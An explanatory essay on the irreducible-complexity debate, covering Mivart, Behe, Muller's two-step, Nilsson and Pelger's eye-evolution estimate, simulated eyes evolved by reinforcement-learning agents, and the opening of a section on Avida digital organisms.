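# How rewarding intermediate steps lets complex features evolve in digital organisms, and what this shows about training AI

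## What is irreducible complexity, and why was it said to rule out gradual evolution?

Many features of living things work only when several parts act together. A heart needs valves as well as muscle, and a flower that relies on bees needs both something to attract them and pollen placed where they will brush against it. Biologists explain such features by natural selection, in which a change spreads when it helps the organisms that carry it. This process has no foresight, and since the nineteenth century critics have doubted that it could assemble anything that is useful only when complete. In 1996 the American biochemist Michael Behe introduced the term "irreducibly complex" for a system of interacting parts that stops working when it loses any one of them, and he argued that gradual evolution could not have built such systems.

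The doubt also applies outside biology, because other processes produce variations and keep the ones that score well. Researchers have bred computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for computing time. Engineers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn reward. In all these settings, the chance of developing a complex feature depends heavily on rewarded intermediate steps, which are stages short of the finished feature that earn reward by themselves. The dispute over irreducible complexity is mostly about whether enough of these steps exist.

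### What natural selection can keep

Organisms pass their genomes, the full set of their hereditary instructions, to their offspring. Copying sometimes introduces errors, called mutations. Because offspring inherit these errors, a population comes to hold many variants, some of which leave more descendants than others. An organism's fitness is its expected rate of reproduction relative to others in its population. A mutation is deleterious if it lowers fitness in the genome where it arises, neutral if it leaves fitness unchanged, and beneficial if it raises fitness.

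Small differences in fitness add up over generations. Suppose one in a thousand members of a population has a mutation, and these carriers leave 1 percent more offspring than the rest. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1 percent a generation, and after a thousand generations carriers make up about 95 percent of the population. This calculation leaves out luck, which matters a great deal while a mutation is rare. An 1867 article in the *North British Review* gave the example of a million births, ten thousand survivors, and a single animal with twice the usual chance of surviving, where the odds against that animal are still about fifty to one.

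How common a mutation becomes through natural selection depends on how well its carriers reproduce in present conditions. A mutation that would be valuable in combination with three others therefore gets no benefit from that combination until the others arrive. Until then, it may persist by chance if it is neutral, but selection tends to remove it if it is harmful.

### Darwin's test and Mivart's objection

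In *On the Origin of Species*, first published in 1859, Darwin wrote that his theory would "absolutely break down" if anyone could demonstrate a complex organ that "numerous, successive, slight modifications" could not possibly have formed. He added that he could find no such case. An organ whose history is merely unknown does not meet this test. Darwin admitted that there are many such organs, and he attributed the gaps in their history to extinction. But he also accepted, in his discussion of the eye, that every intermediate form between a simple eye and a perfect one had to be useful to the animal that had it.

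The English biologist St George Jackson Mivart based his objection on that requirement. He had at first supported natural selection, but in *On the Genesis of Species* (1871) he became one of its most capable opponents. He accepted evolution but thought that some undiscovered natural law must work alongside selection. He agreed that selection could preserve and extend a structure that was already useful, but argued that it could not explain the structure's first slight beginnings, which he called the incipient stages.

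Mivart's examples raise two objections. The first is that early changes are too small to help. A long neck lets a giraffe browse on trees in a drought, but The Spectator, reviewing the book, asked what good a minute lengthening was to the first giraffe that had it. The calculation above greatly weakens this objection, since even a very small advantage can carry a mutation through a population if the mutation survives its first generations. The second objection is about parts that have to join. Mivart observed that the eye forms in the embryo from an ingrowth of skin and an outgrowth of the brain, and that such structures are useless "until so far developed as to effect the requisite junctions". The calculation doesn't answer this objection if an unjoined part gives no advantage at all.

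Mivart used a calculation from another critic, J. J. Murphy, to show how unlikely the second case would be. If each favourable variation occurs once in *m* births, and *x* of them must coincide before anything improves, the chance that one newborn has them all is 1/*m*^*x*. With *m* at 1,000 and *x* at 10, the chance is one in 10^30, so small that no population on Earth could be expected to produce such a newborn.

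The calculation is correct, but it assumes that none of the ten variations is useful without the other nine. If each variation is useful when it appears and spreads before the next one arises, the population waits about 1,000 births for each, or about 10,000 births for all ten, plus the time each needs to spread and an allowance for those lost by chance. The wait is much shorter because the population acquires the variations one at a time, so the separate waits are added instead of the small probabilities being multiplied. Darwin made the same reply without the numbers, saying there was no need to suppose that the modifications were simultaneous if they were slight and gradual. He still took Mivart seriously, calling the collected objections "a formidable array" and giving much of a new chapter in the sixth edition of the *Origin of Species* to answering them. One heading in that chapter,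 "Gradations of structure with changed functions", anticipates much of the later argument.

### Behe's argument

The idea that an animal's parts depend on one another too closely for any of them to change alone is older than Darwin. *Irreducible Complexity*, a set of lecture slides by Rogers (2015), begins the idea's history with a passage on the organism as a closed system of corresponding parts. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier held this view and used it to argue against the transmutation of species. Behe applied the idea to molecules in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), which accepts that living things share ancestors and disputes only that mutation and selection could have produced certain machinery inside cells. His main examples are the bacterial flagellum, a rotating filament that drives a bacterium through liquid; the cascade of proteins that makes blood clot; and the system that carries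 proteins between compartments of a cell. He concluded that an intelligent agent had designed them. Biologists generally reject the argument and regard intelligent design as pseudoscience. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), a case about teaching intelligent design in American public schools, the court found that peer-reviewed research had refuted Behe's claim.

*Reply to My Critics* (Behe, 2001) repeats the book's definition of an irreducibly complex system as a single system of "several well-matched, interacting parts that contribute to the basic function", where removing any one part makes the system "effectively cease functioning". Behe's example is a mousetrap with a platform, a spring, a hammer, a catch and a holding bar. Without its spring, the trap catches no mice at all.

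Written out with the mousetrap in mind, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection can keep a stage only if that stage already works. A trap that catches nothing gives its owner no advantage over having no trap.
2. Gradual evolution reaches a system by adding parts, one at a time, to a simpler system that does the same job in the same way.
3. An irreducibly complex system that lacks any one of its parts does not work.
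4. Every stage before the last therefore lacked a part and did not work, so selection could not have kept any of them.

Premise 3 is true by definition of any irreducibly complex system. Premise 1 is roughly right, although a useless change can survive for a while by chance. The error is in premise 2, as Theobald (2006) also argues in *The Mullerian Two-Step*, an essay for the Talk.Origins Archive, a collection of replies to creationist arguments. The argument considers only undoing the addition of a part, but evolution also changes and removes parts.

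Suppose a present-day system has parts A, B and C. Removing C leaves today's versions of A and B. But the ancestor that had not yet acquired C had older versions of A and B, and perhaps also a part D that its descendants have since lost. The failure of today's A and B without C is therefore no evidence of how well that ancestor's system worked. A part can be essential now even if it wasn't when it first appeared. *Irreducible Complexity*, a University of Utah teaching page, explains that showing an organ fails when it loses a part is not enough to show that the organ could not have evolved.

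A dispute over blood clotting shows what the removal test can and cannot establish. The biochemist Russell Doolittle had argued that the clotting system could manage with fewer proteins. He cited mice bred to lack both fibrinogen, from which the body makes clots, and plasminogen, from which it makes the enzyme that later dissolves them. He wrote that these mice were normal for all practical purposes. Behe checked the experiment and found that Doolittle had misread it. The mice could not form clots, they bled, and the females died if they became pregnant. Behe was right that a modern mouse needs fibrinogen to clot. But the experiment could not show what an early vertebrate needed, because every other protein in those mice had evolved alongside fibrinogen for a long time.

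After criticism from the philosopher Robert Pennock, Behe acknowledged an "asymmetry" in his definition. It concerns removing parts from a working system, whereas natural selection has to bring parts together. He called this a defect and hoped to repair it in later work. From the start, he had claimed only that such systems could not arise *directly*, meaning by continuously improving one function that keeps working by the same mechanism. He conceded in his book that an indirect route remained possible, but held that it became rapidly less likely as the number of interacting parts increased. His definition does not support that claim about probability. To establish it, he would have to show that indirect routes are rare, and biologists had described several long before he wrote.

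### Routes around the missing part

Co-option is the reuse of an existing part or function for a new function. Darwin relied on it heavily. His best-known example is the swim-bladder of fishes, which he believed had changed from a float into the lung. (Zoologists now think the change mostly ran the other way, which supports the argument equally well.) His barnacles are a better example. Stalked barnacles have two small folds of skin that hold the eggs in place with a sticky secretion and also help the animal breathe very slightly. Barnacles that sit directly on the rock have large, much-folded gills in the same position. Darwin inferred that the folds had become the gills by growing larger and losing their glands. He remarked that if all the stalked barnacles had died out, no one would have guessed that the gills first served to keep eggs from washing away.

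A part that is useless without the others now may still have been useful before they arrived, because co-option can give an existing part a new function. The cell biologist Kenneth Miller, a witness at the Dover trial, made this point central to his reply to Behe. In *Ken Miller's Guest Post, Part Two*, he says the evidence in court established that individual parts of the clotting system, the flagellum and the immune system have functions of their own. That is enough to refute the claim that a fragment of such a system must be useless, but it does not show how the whole system evolved. Parts that come from elsewhere still have to fit together, and a full explanation of the flagellum must show that the fit could improve through steps that were each useful.

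A system can also become irreducibly complex by losing something that once supported it. A stone arch collapses if any of its main stones is removed, yet masons build it one stone at a time over a wooden frame, which they then take away. In 1985 the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith used this comparison for the interlocking chemistry of the cell, whose components, he thought, must have depended on something else before they could depend on each other. Darwin gave the example of fish that breathe with gills and a swim bladder at once. While two organs share a task, selection can improve one with the other as a reserve. Once the improved organ can do all the work, the other is free to change its function or disappear. A later observer sees one organ on which the animal's life depends and no trace of the help it once had. The parts that would explain a system's past may therefore be gone, which is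 why, as *Evolving Complex Stuff*, on The Panda's Thumb, points out, taking the present system apart cannot be relied on to recover that past.

The geneticist Hermann J. Muller, who later won a Nobel prize, described the route that most directly answers Behe's argument. It needs no change of function and no lost scaffold. In *Genetic Variability, Twin Hybrids and Constant Hybrids* (1918), Muller described organisms as machines built up gradually, in which many characters that were "originally merely an asset finally became necessary" because other characters had changed to depend on them. He predicted that if evolution works by adding parts and later adjusting them, the loss of almost any part should now be harmful, so most mutations should be harmful and many of them lethal. In 1939 he used the same idea to explain why evolution seldom runs backwards. Once later characters depend on a formerly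 new one, it can no longer "be withdrawn with impunity". Muller thus expected indispensable parts to be an ordinary product of gradual evolution, 78 years before Behe offered them as evidence against it.

Theobald reduces the process to two steps, adding a part and then making it necessary. He uses a bridge as an example. Three stones stand side by side across a gap, and people can walk over them. Someone lays a long flat stone on top of all three and later removes the middle stone from underneath. People could cross the bridge at every stage, but it now needs all three of its remaining stones.

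The bridge shows that the sequence is possible but doesn't explain why each change would be an advantage, which is clearer with a pair of proteins. The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr had put Muller's reasoning to Behe in terms of a part A and a part B, and Behe worked out how this might happen in a cell. Protein A does some job weakly, and protein B happens to bind to A and stabilize it in its active shape. Mutations then alter A so that it works better with B attached but no longer works at all without it. The figures below are invented, and only their order matters.

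| Stage | Parts present | Activity | Activity without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | A and B | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | altered A, and B | 20 | 0 |

Activity rises at each stage, so selection favours each change when it occurs. At stage 2, B is useful but not essential. By stage 3 the system passes the removal test for irreducible complexity, and it has evolved by the direct route, with one function improving throughout. Even William Dembski, the other leading advocate of intelligent design, accepted in 2004 that an irreducibly complex system might arise by gradually co-opting parts that are dispensable at first and later become indispensable.

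Behe accepted that his definition covered such cases and proposed to exclude them by specifying that an irreducibly complex system is *necessarily* composed of several parts, because no single part could do the job by the same mechanism. A flagellum that works by paddling needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor. Gated transport in the cell needs a mark on the cargo, something to recognise the mark, and a gate. He argued that neither system has a single part A that does the job badly until a part B is added.

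This distinction is fair, but it makes the problem much smaller. Behe says the flagellum requires about forty gene products, but he lists only three necessary components: a paddle, a rotor and a motor. Muller's process could explain how a crude three-part swimmer developed into the present flagellum. It would not explain how the three parts first came together. Co-option is the obvious candidate for that step, since a part that cannot swim by itself may have another function. Whether the parts did have other functions is a biological question that refining the definition cannot settle.

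### From systems to pathways

In 2000 Behe offered a second, much better definition, which he called evolutionary. It applies to a pathway instead of a system. A pathway is irreducibly complex if it contains "one or more unselected steps", meaning mutations that are necessary for the result but that selection does not favour when they occur. The number of such steps is the pathway's degree of irreducible complexity.

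By this definition, the protein example has degree zero, even though its end product fails without B. The same end product would have degree one if B had brought no benefit when it arrived and had survived by chance until A changed. A single organ can therefore lie at the end of several pathways with different degrees, and dissecting the organ can't reveal which one its ancestors took. To apply the definition, a biologist has to find out by experiment which intermediates were possible and how each affected its carrier's fitness. An unselected step makes a pathway slower but not impossible, so the definition also allows for answers between "impossible" and "easy".

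Behe's next book shifted its focus from irreducibly complex structures to mutation rates, according to a review in The Christian Century. His main case was the malaria parasite, which needs one mutation to resist the drug atovaquone but two to resist chloroquine. The review puts chloroquine resistance at about a hundred million times less likely. From this Behe argued that structures involving three or more different kinds of protein lie beyond what Darwinian evolution could reasonably have achieved in the whole history of life. As in Murphy's calculation, the steep fall in probability applies only where the first mutation is useless without the second. To extend the argument from one drug to all protein machinery, Behe needed evidence that the intermediates of that machinery were generally useless, and a single case of resistance that requires two mutations at once doesn't provide it.

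Both sides cited the same bacterial experiment as evidence. Barry Hall of the University of Rochester took the gut bacterium *E. coli* and deleted its gene for the enzyme that splits the sugar lactose, and the bacteria evolved a replacement. Miller presented this as the evolution of an irreducibly complex system in the laboratory. Behe replied that Hall had removed only one part of the system, and that the replacement was an existing enzyme that could already split a little lactose. He also said Hall had kept a chemical in the growth medium that switched on the protein that lets lactose into the cell. Without that chemical, the evolved strains did not grow on lactose.

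Behe's description is accurate, and he concluded that the experiment supported design. A more natural reading is that it shows why intermediates matter, because Hall's conditions determined which steps selection could reward. The old enzyme's slight activity gave selection something to improve, and the added chemical ensured that an improved enzyme had lactose to work on. With both in place, the mutations benefited the bacteria and spread. Without the chemical, the same mutations would not have helped the bacteria use lactose, however often they occurred.

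Behe proposed a harder test, which was to put bacteria that lack a flagellum under pressure to move and see whether anything as complex as a flagellum appears within ten thousand generations. Nobody can run such a test on the organs that started the argument, and most of the intermediate forms are extinct. The eye is a partial exception, because living animals have eyes of many levels of complexity, from a patch of pigmented cells to the lens and retina of an eagle.

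## Could an eye evolve through small steps that each improve vision?

Darwin conceded that the formation of the eye by natural selection "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest possible degree". He then argued that the difficulty of believing this lay only in our imagination, provided that eyes vary, that offspring inherit the variations, and that a series of useful gradations connects a simple eye to a perfect one. Critics have quoted the concession ever since, usually without the argument. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), a paper on colour vision and camera design that accepts evolution, attributes to Darwin the view that natural selection producing the eye "can hardly be considered real", but in the first edition of the *Origin of Species* those words describe the difficulty.

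### From a patch of cells to a lens

Fossils preserve little of an eye's soft tissue, so Darwin built his series from living animals. Some very simple animals have clusters of pigment cells with no nerve, which can only distinguish light from darkness. In certain starfish, small pits in the pigment layer hold a clear jelly with a bulging surface, which concentrates light without forming an image. The lancelet, a small fish-like relative of the vertebrates, has a little sac of transparent skin with a nerve and a pigment lining. In a student review of later research, Bessen (2016) judges that Darwin's sequence still holds up well. The series shows that simple eyes are useful to the animals that have them, although it does not trace a line of ancestors.

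Each stage adds something useful. A flat patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal tell day from night and notice a passing shadow. Dark pigment on one side of the cells blocks light from that side, so the animal can also turn towards or away from the light. If the patch sinks into a pit, the walls shade different cells from different directions, and the animal can begin to compare one part of its surroundings with another. Narrowing the mouth of the pit sharpens the comparison, because each cell then receives light from a smaller part of the scene. The chambered nautilus, a relative of the octopus, has a pinhole eye of this kind.

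Narrowing a pinhole sharpens the image but also dims it, since halving the width of the opening lets in only a quarter as much light. A lens removes most of this conflict. It bends the light that arrives across a wide opening so that light from one point in the scene lands on one point of the retina, the sheet of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. The image can then be both sharp and bright, and the animal can pick out food or a predator at a distance.

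This order of stages answers part of Mivart's objection about parts that have to join. In a vertebrate embryo, the ingrowth of skin he described becomes the lens, and the outgrowth of the brain becomes the retina. A retina in a cup already detects light and its direction, so a lens that appeared later could improve an eye that already worked. Camera-type eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, can also form without this junction of skin and brain. Octopuses and squid have such eyes, which form from infoldings of the body surface.

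### Nilsson and Pelger's calculation

There are large gaps between Darwin's living examples, so they do not establish that small useful steps connect each eye to the next, or how long those steps would take. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, biologists at Lund University in Sweden, describe a route from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to the kind of focused eye that fish have, and calculate how many generations it would take.

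"A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve" models an eye's evolution and measures each stage by its acuity, the finest detail the eye can detect. Acuity depends on how much the eye blurs the scene and how much light it collects, because dim images are noisier. The model starts with a circular patch of light-sensitive cells between a layer of dark pigment below and a clear protective layer above. At first, deepening the patch into a pit raises acuity fastest. Once the pit is as deep as it is wide, narrowing its opening raises acuity faster than deepening it further does. Eventually, narrowing the opening stops helping because the loss of light outweighs the gain in sharpness.

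From there, acuity can improve only with a lens. The lens begins as a region of the clear filling with a slightly higher refractive index, meaning that it bends light more strongly. Cells can raise the index by packing in more protein. Even a weak lens reduces the blur a little, so selection for acuity would favour the first trace of one. The lens then becomes rounder and moves to the centre of the eye's curvature, while the rim of the old opening stretches into an iris. The best lens of this type has an index of 1.52 at its centre and a focal length 2.55 times its radius, a proportion biologists call Matthiessen's ratio.

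Acuity rises all the way along this route, so if Nilsson and Pelger have the optics right, each stage has an advantage over the one before it. Behe later defined the degree of irreducible complexity as the number of unselected steps in a pathway. By that definition, the degree for the shape of the eye would be zero.

They measured the length of the route by dividing each change of shape or material into steps of 1 percent. A length that grows by 1 percent at a time doubles after about 70 steps, because 1.01^70 is about 2. Adding up the steps for every part of the eye gave 1,829. These steps are spread over many different changes, so no part of the eye comes close to growing by all 1,829. Lengthening a single structure by that many steps would make it 1.01^1,829, or about 80 million, times as long as it began.

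The number of generations comes from a standard formula in breeding, which predicts how far the average of a trait moves in one generation:

R = h² × i × σ

The response, R, is the change in the average from parents to offspring. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much individuals differ from one another, and the intensity of selection, i, is how many standard deviations the successful parents are above the average. Nilsson and Pelger set h² at 0.5, i at 0.01, and σ at 1% of the average.

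Suppose the pits in a population are 100 micrometres deep on average. The standard deviation is then 1 micrometre, and the parents, weighted by the number of offspring they leave, have pits 100.01 micrometres deep. Their offspring inherit half of the extra 0.01, so the new average is 100.005 micrometres. As a proportion, R = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percent in a generation. A 1 percent step takes about 199 generations at that rate. For the whole route, the number of generations *n* satisfies

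1.00005^*n* = 1.01^1,829 ≈ 80,129,540

and taking logarithms gives *n* = 18.199 / 0.000049999, or 363,992. A small aquatic animal has about one generation a year, so the eye could evolve in less than 400,000 years.

Nilsson and Pelger called the estimate pessimistic because they chose deliberately low values for the strength of selection and the amount of variation. If both were five times higher, the same changes would take about 14,600 generations. They also assumed that the changes happened one after another, although several parts of the eye could evolve at the same time.

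The calculation's assumptions are much less conservative for everything except the rate. It assumes that the starting tissue already senses light and has pigment and a transparent cover, that selection favours acuity in every generation, and that heritable variation never runs out. It leaves out the genes that build the eye, and the nerves and brain that have to use a better image. Darwin had similarly set aside the question of how a nerve becomes sensitive to light, writing that it "hardly concerns us more than how life itself originated".

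### The dispute over the calculation

This work was a theoretical model, but many people learned of it as a computer simulation of evolution. In *River Out of Eden* (1995), the biologist Richard Dawkins described computer models that mutated at random while an eye took shape on the screen. The physicist Matt Young also called the work a computer simulation. When David Berlinski, a writer critical of Darwin's theory, asked Nilsson about this in 2001, Nilsson replied that the article "is not based on computer simulation of eye evolution". He said he knew of nobody who had made such a simulation, though his own group was trying to. *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, an article in a journal for teachers of evolution, also corrects "simulation" to "theoretical model".

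Nilsson and Pelger used optics to choose the path themselves, then calculated its length. A simulation of evolution would instead make random changes to a population and copy the variants that score best, so it could get stuck or find a path that nobody expected. Their result shows that a path of rising acuity exists and that weak selection could take a population along it quickly, but not that random mutations would supply the changes the path requires.

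In *A Scientific Scandal*, published in the American magazine *Commentary*, Berlinski (2003) sets out the calculation fairly fully, corrects Dawkins and Young, and suggests that "scientific fraud" is a suitable name for the affair. He was right about the simulation, but the charge of fraud is harder to support, since by his own account the original paper never mentions a computer or a simulation, and the error was in other people's descriptions of it.

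Berlinski asks what units the paper's 1 percent steps are in, but a percentage needs no units. He also says he has no idea why Nilsson and Pelger match steps to generations as they do, although he correctly copied out the response formula that matches them. His complaint that the six-page paper gives no details of the calculations behind the 1,829 steps is more reasonable, because a reader cannot easily check the number. He adds that if each step improved acuity by only half as much as Nilsson and Pelger assume, the eye would need twice as many steps.

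That is true, but doubling the steps only doubles the time. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| None | 364,000 |
| Twice as many steps | 728,000 |
| Selection ten times weaker | 3.6 million |
| Selection ten times weaker and twice as many steps | 7.3 million |

Animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years, so even the last figure is short by comparison. Multiplying the estimated time by two or by twenty would therefore barely weaken the argument. To seriously weaken it, a critic would have to show that some stage brings no benefit, or that the variation it needs never arises.

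Berlinski's main argument is of this second sort. He says that the model contains no random variation and therefore gives natural selection nothing to do. He illustrates this by changing the word "at" to "do" in two steps, through "ao". By design, this takes two changes, but he says that drawing letters at random from an urn would take 26 × 26 = 676 draws on average. That is the average only if both letters must come up together. If the first correct letter stays in place while the drawing continues for the second, the average is 26 + 26 = 52. Berlinski multiplied where he should have added, as Murphy did. The intermediate "ao" is useless in English, but every intermediate eye on Nilsson and Pelger's route sees better than the one before.

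The response formula includes variation as σ. In any large population some animals have slightly deeper pits than others, so selection on depth does not have to wait for a rare mutation. The formula assumes that mutation keeps replenishing these differences for hundreds of thousands of generations. That assumption is easy to accept for the depth of a pit or the width of an opening, but less obvious for a new material such as the substance of a lens. Many animals got lens material by co-opting existing proteins, and several of their lens proteins are enzymes or stress proteins that also work elsewhere in the body.

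The calculation also ignores the energy and space that a larger eye needs. Berlinski raises this kind of objection when he asks whether a modest improvement in sensitivity to light would justify rebuilding a skull to make an eye socket. His example is a poor one, because snails and jellyfish have eyes but no skull.

*Commentary* continued the argument later in 2003 with an exchange between Berlinski and Nilsson. In an undergraduate physics thesis, *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*, Rhodes (2007) raises a difficulty that Berlinski did not. A population may stay for a long time with a design that is better than all similar designs, even though a much better but less similar one exists. Rhodes used genetic algorithms, programs that mutate and select candidate solutions, and concluded that a calculation which ignores such delays underestimates the time by a factor of at least five.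 Five times Nilsson and Pelger's figure is about 1.8 million generations.

### Why eyes took much longer

Bessen reports that most researchers think vertebrate eyes took about 100 million years to evolve, beginning about 600 million years ago. Nilsson and Pelger's figure of 400,000 years is compatible with this because they calculated how fast an eye could evolve if selection never stopped favouring sharper vision. The gap of more than two hundredfold suggests that selection on real eyes was far less constant.

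In later work, Nilsson argues that selection rewards sharp vision only through the behaviour it makes possible, and that many useful behaviours need very little of it. *Spectral responses across a dorsal–ventral array of dermal sensilla in the medicinal leech* summarises his four classes of behaviour that use light. Behaviours in the first class depend only on overall brightness, which is enough to set a daily clock. Those in the second depend on the direction of light, as when an animal keeps its body the right way up. The third class needs a coarse image and the fourth a fine one.

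*The Evolution of Visual Roles* (Nilsson, 2022) says that the first image-forming eyes probably had only a few pixels, each measuring light from a different direction. These eyes made animals better at finding a suitable place to live and positioning themselves within it, which they already did with a single directional sensor. Pursuit, escape and visual communication became possible only when resolution was good enough for animals to see one another. An eye might therefore stay much the same for a very long time, until some new use made better resolution worth having.

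Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, calls this pattern "task-punctuated evolution". He identifies four innovations that made efficient eyes possible: good light-absorbing pigments, screening pigment that lets the eye tell where light comes from, folded membranes that hold more of the light-absorbing pigment, and focusing optics. *What Drives Bird Vision?*, a 2017 review, takes him to mean that the early changes to camera eyes were neither continuous nor incremental. This view drops the 1994 calculation's assumption of constant selection, but it does not require large single mutations, because a burst of 400,000 generations, each changing the eye by a tiny amount, would look sudden in a history of 100 million years.

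Some of the earliest steps still exist in living animals. The larva of *Platynereis*, a marine worm, uses simple eyes to steer towards or away from light. *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation* traces the nerve circuit involved and describes the arrangement as a two-pixel eye, which probably preceded low-resolution vision. In *Platynereis* and several related worms and molluscs, the larval eyes grow into adult eyes with hundreds or thousands of light-sensitive cells. This growth happens within one lifetime, so it cannot prove how eyes evolved. But the 1994 calculation left out the nervous system, and the larva shows that one can make good use of a very simple eye.

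Eyes have also evolved separately at least 40 times, according to a count cited in *Paleoinspired Vision*. This would be very surprising if evolving an eye required a long run of useless mutations. However, these origins were not fully independent. Nilsson's 2009 review finds that the light-sensitive systems of different animals share many components, which evolution has repeatedly duplicated and put to new uses. A lineage that evolves a new eye usually starts with inherited light-sensitive proteins and cells. The repeated origins are therefore good evidence that the later stages are easy to reach, but they reveal little about how hard it was to evolve the first light-sensitive cell.

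Eyes also do not always improve. Vertebrates had four-colour vision about 518 million years ago, early mammals lost two of the four colour channels, and some primates later regained a third channel. *Paleoinspired Vision* reproduces this history with a program that adjusts the colour sensitivity of an artificial eye to suit its task. The program also favours small, smooth changes, so it cannot test whether evolution had to be gradual.

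### Eyes evolved in a computer

Simulations of the kind that Nilsson told Berlinski were unfinished now exist. Williams (2011), in *Simulation for the Evolution of the Australian Netting Spider PM Eye*, randomly varied 13 features of a model spider eye. The program produced hundreds of eyes optically as good as the real one, the first after 8 million to 35 million cycles. These numbers can't be compared with the 364,000 generations, because a program cycle is not a generation of spiders. The project also aimed to match the optical quality of one particular eye, whereas natural selection has no such target.

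In *What if eye...?* (2025), Tiwary, Young and colleagues, including Nilsson, built a simulated world in which simple spherical agents move about using what their eyes detect. The researchers did not choose the eye's design in advance. They rewarded the agents for their behaviour, not for having a sharp image or a lens.

The simulation has two loops. In the outer loop, a search program keeps a population of 16 designs and alters features such as the number of eyes and the number of light receptors in each. In the inner loop, each new design receives an untrained neural network as its brain, which learns to control the agent's speed and direction through reinforcement learning. The trained agent then attempts a test six times, and its average score is the design's fitness. The search program uses these fitness scores to produce the next generation.

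Tiwary and colleagues evolved agents on two tasks, running each task five times with different random seeds. Every population began with a single one-receptor eye. In the navigation task, agents gained fitness by moving through a maze and lost some for hitting walls. They first evolved many one-receptor eyes spread around the body. From about the fifteenth generation, designs with fewer eyes and more receptors in each began to replace the earlier ones, and most ended with seven eyes of four receptors each. In the detection task, agents had to reach a "food" sphere and avoid "poison" spheres that differed from it only in the orientation of a fine pattern. These agents evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. The results fit well with Nilsson's argument that the task determines which kind of eye is useful.

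In a second experiment, on the lens, the experimenters started with the eyes from the detection task and at first let only the width of the pupil change. Over 30 generations the pupil shrank from fully open to nearly a pinhole, and fitness levelled off because the image had become too dark. The experimenters then let the population evolve a light-bending element in front of the retina. Performance fell at first because the new elements had random shapes. By generation 50 the elements were slightly convex, and after that they became proper lenses while the pupils widened again. By generation 130 agents were finding the food reliably, whereas those with pinhole eyes had found it only by chance.

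Nilsson and Pelger had derived the same succession from optics, and here selection on behaviour produced it. The early fall in performance is a reason for caution, however. Nilsson and Pelger's lens begins as a faint thickening that helps immediately, whereas the simulated lens began as a random shape that did harm, and it spread only because the experimenters had enabled lenses for the whole population. The experiment therefore shows selection turning a bad lens into a good one, but gives less support to the claim that the first trace of a lens would be an advantage.

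The search method is also more capable than natural mutation because it tracks which combinations of changes have gone with high scores and proposes similar ones. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that the "genes" specify the width of the pupil and the shape of the lens directly, with no embryo in between. Because each brain learns from scratch, a new eye never has to work with nerves that evolved for an old one. Unlike the 1994 calculation, though, the study does include a brain. Larger networks improved performance only when the eyes also became sharper, so beyond a certain point, improving one helped little without improving the other.

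Finally, the scoring rewarded partial success. An agent in the detection task earned a large reward for reaching the food and a small one for each bit of distance it closed, so a design that could barely steer in the right direction scored higher than a blind one. The navigation task also rewarded partial progress, so comparing the two tasks does not show whether these eyes would have evolved if only complete success had counted.

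## How did digital organisms evolve a complex logic function?

Digital organisms are self-copying computer programs that compete for computing time. Researchers can bring back every ancestor of a digital organism and remove its parts one by one to see what stops working, which nobody can do with an eye. The microbiologist Richard Lenski, the computer scientist Charles Ofria, the physicist Christoph Adami and the philosopher Robert Pennock published an experiment of this kind in 2003. Pennock is the critic who had led Behe to acknowledge the asymmetry in his definition. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* describes how 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, a logic function that returns 1 wherever two input bits are equal. An organism has to execute many instructions in a suitable order to perform EQU, and it gets no reward for an answer that is almost right.

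### How Avida works

The experiment used Avida, software that Adami and his students began developing at the California Institute of Technology in the early 1990s. Its forerunner was Tierra, in which the ecologist Tom Ray had shown that self-copying programs could evolve. In *Digital Evolution*, a magazine feature about the field, O'Neill (2003) reports that Adami wanted a system he could experiment on the way Lenski experimented on bacteria. Adami thought Avida's most important advance over Tierra was its ability to reward programs for doing computations. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* reports that Avida has since become the most widely used platform for research on digital evolution.

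An Avida organism's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. A virtual processor executes the instructions in order, unless one makes it jump. The processor has three registers, AX, BX and CX, which each hold a string of 32 bits, and two stacks for storing more strings. Some instructions copy the genome and divide off an offspring. Others move strings around, compare them or do arithmetic. The input-output instruction sends a register's contents to the environment and replaces them with a new input. Three instructions do nothing alone but can change which register a neighbouring instruction uses.

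Only one instruction, nand, performs logic. It compares two strings position by position and returns 0 only where both have a 1. To perform any other logic function, an organism has to build it out of nands.

The ancestor was a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen copied the genome, and the other 35 were copies of a single instruction that did nothing. The ancestor had no nand or input-output instruction, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest rewarded function.

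When an organism copied its genome, each instruction had a 0.25 percent chance of changing into another one, chosen at random. Each copied genome also had a 5 percent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 percent chance of losing one. For a genome of 50 instructions, this comes to an average of 0.125 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per offspring. Occasionally a genome divided unevenly, which deleted or duplicated several instructions at once.

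Each population began as 3,600 identical copies of the ancestor, which filled the grid. An offspring landed in its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it and killed whatever was there, so organisms competed for space. The fastest to reproduce took over more of the grid. Each run lasted 100,000 updates. An update is the time in which the average organism executes 30 instructions. The ancestor executed 189 instructions to produce an offspring, so a run lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's pace. The 50 populations differed only in their random numbers.

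The experimenters chose the rewards but did not decide which mutations would help. A mutation's effect on fitness came from running the altered program, and most mutations were harmful or neutral. Nilsson and Pelger's calculation, by contrast, followed a path they had picked.

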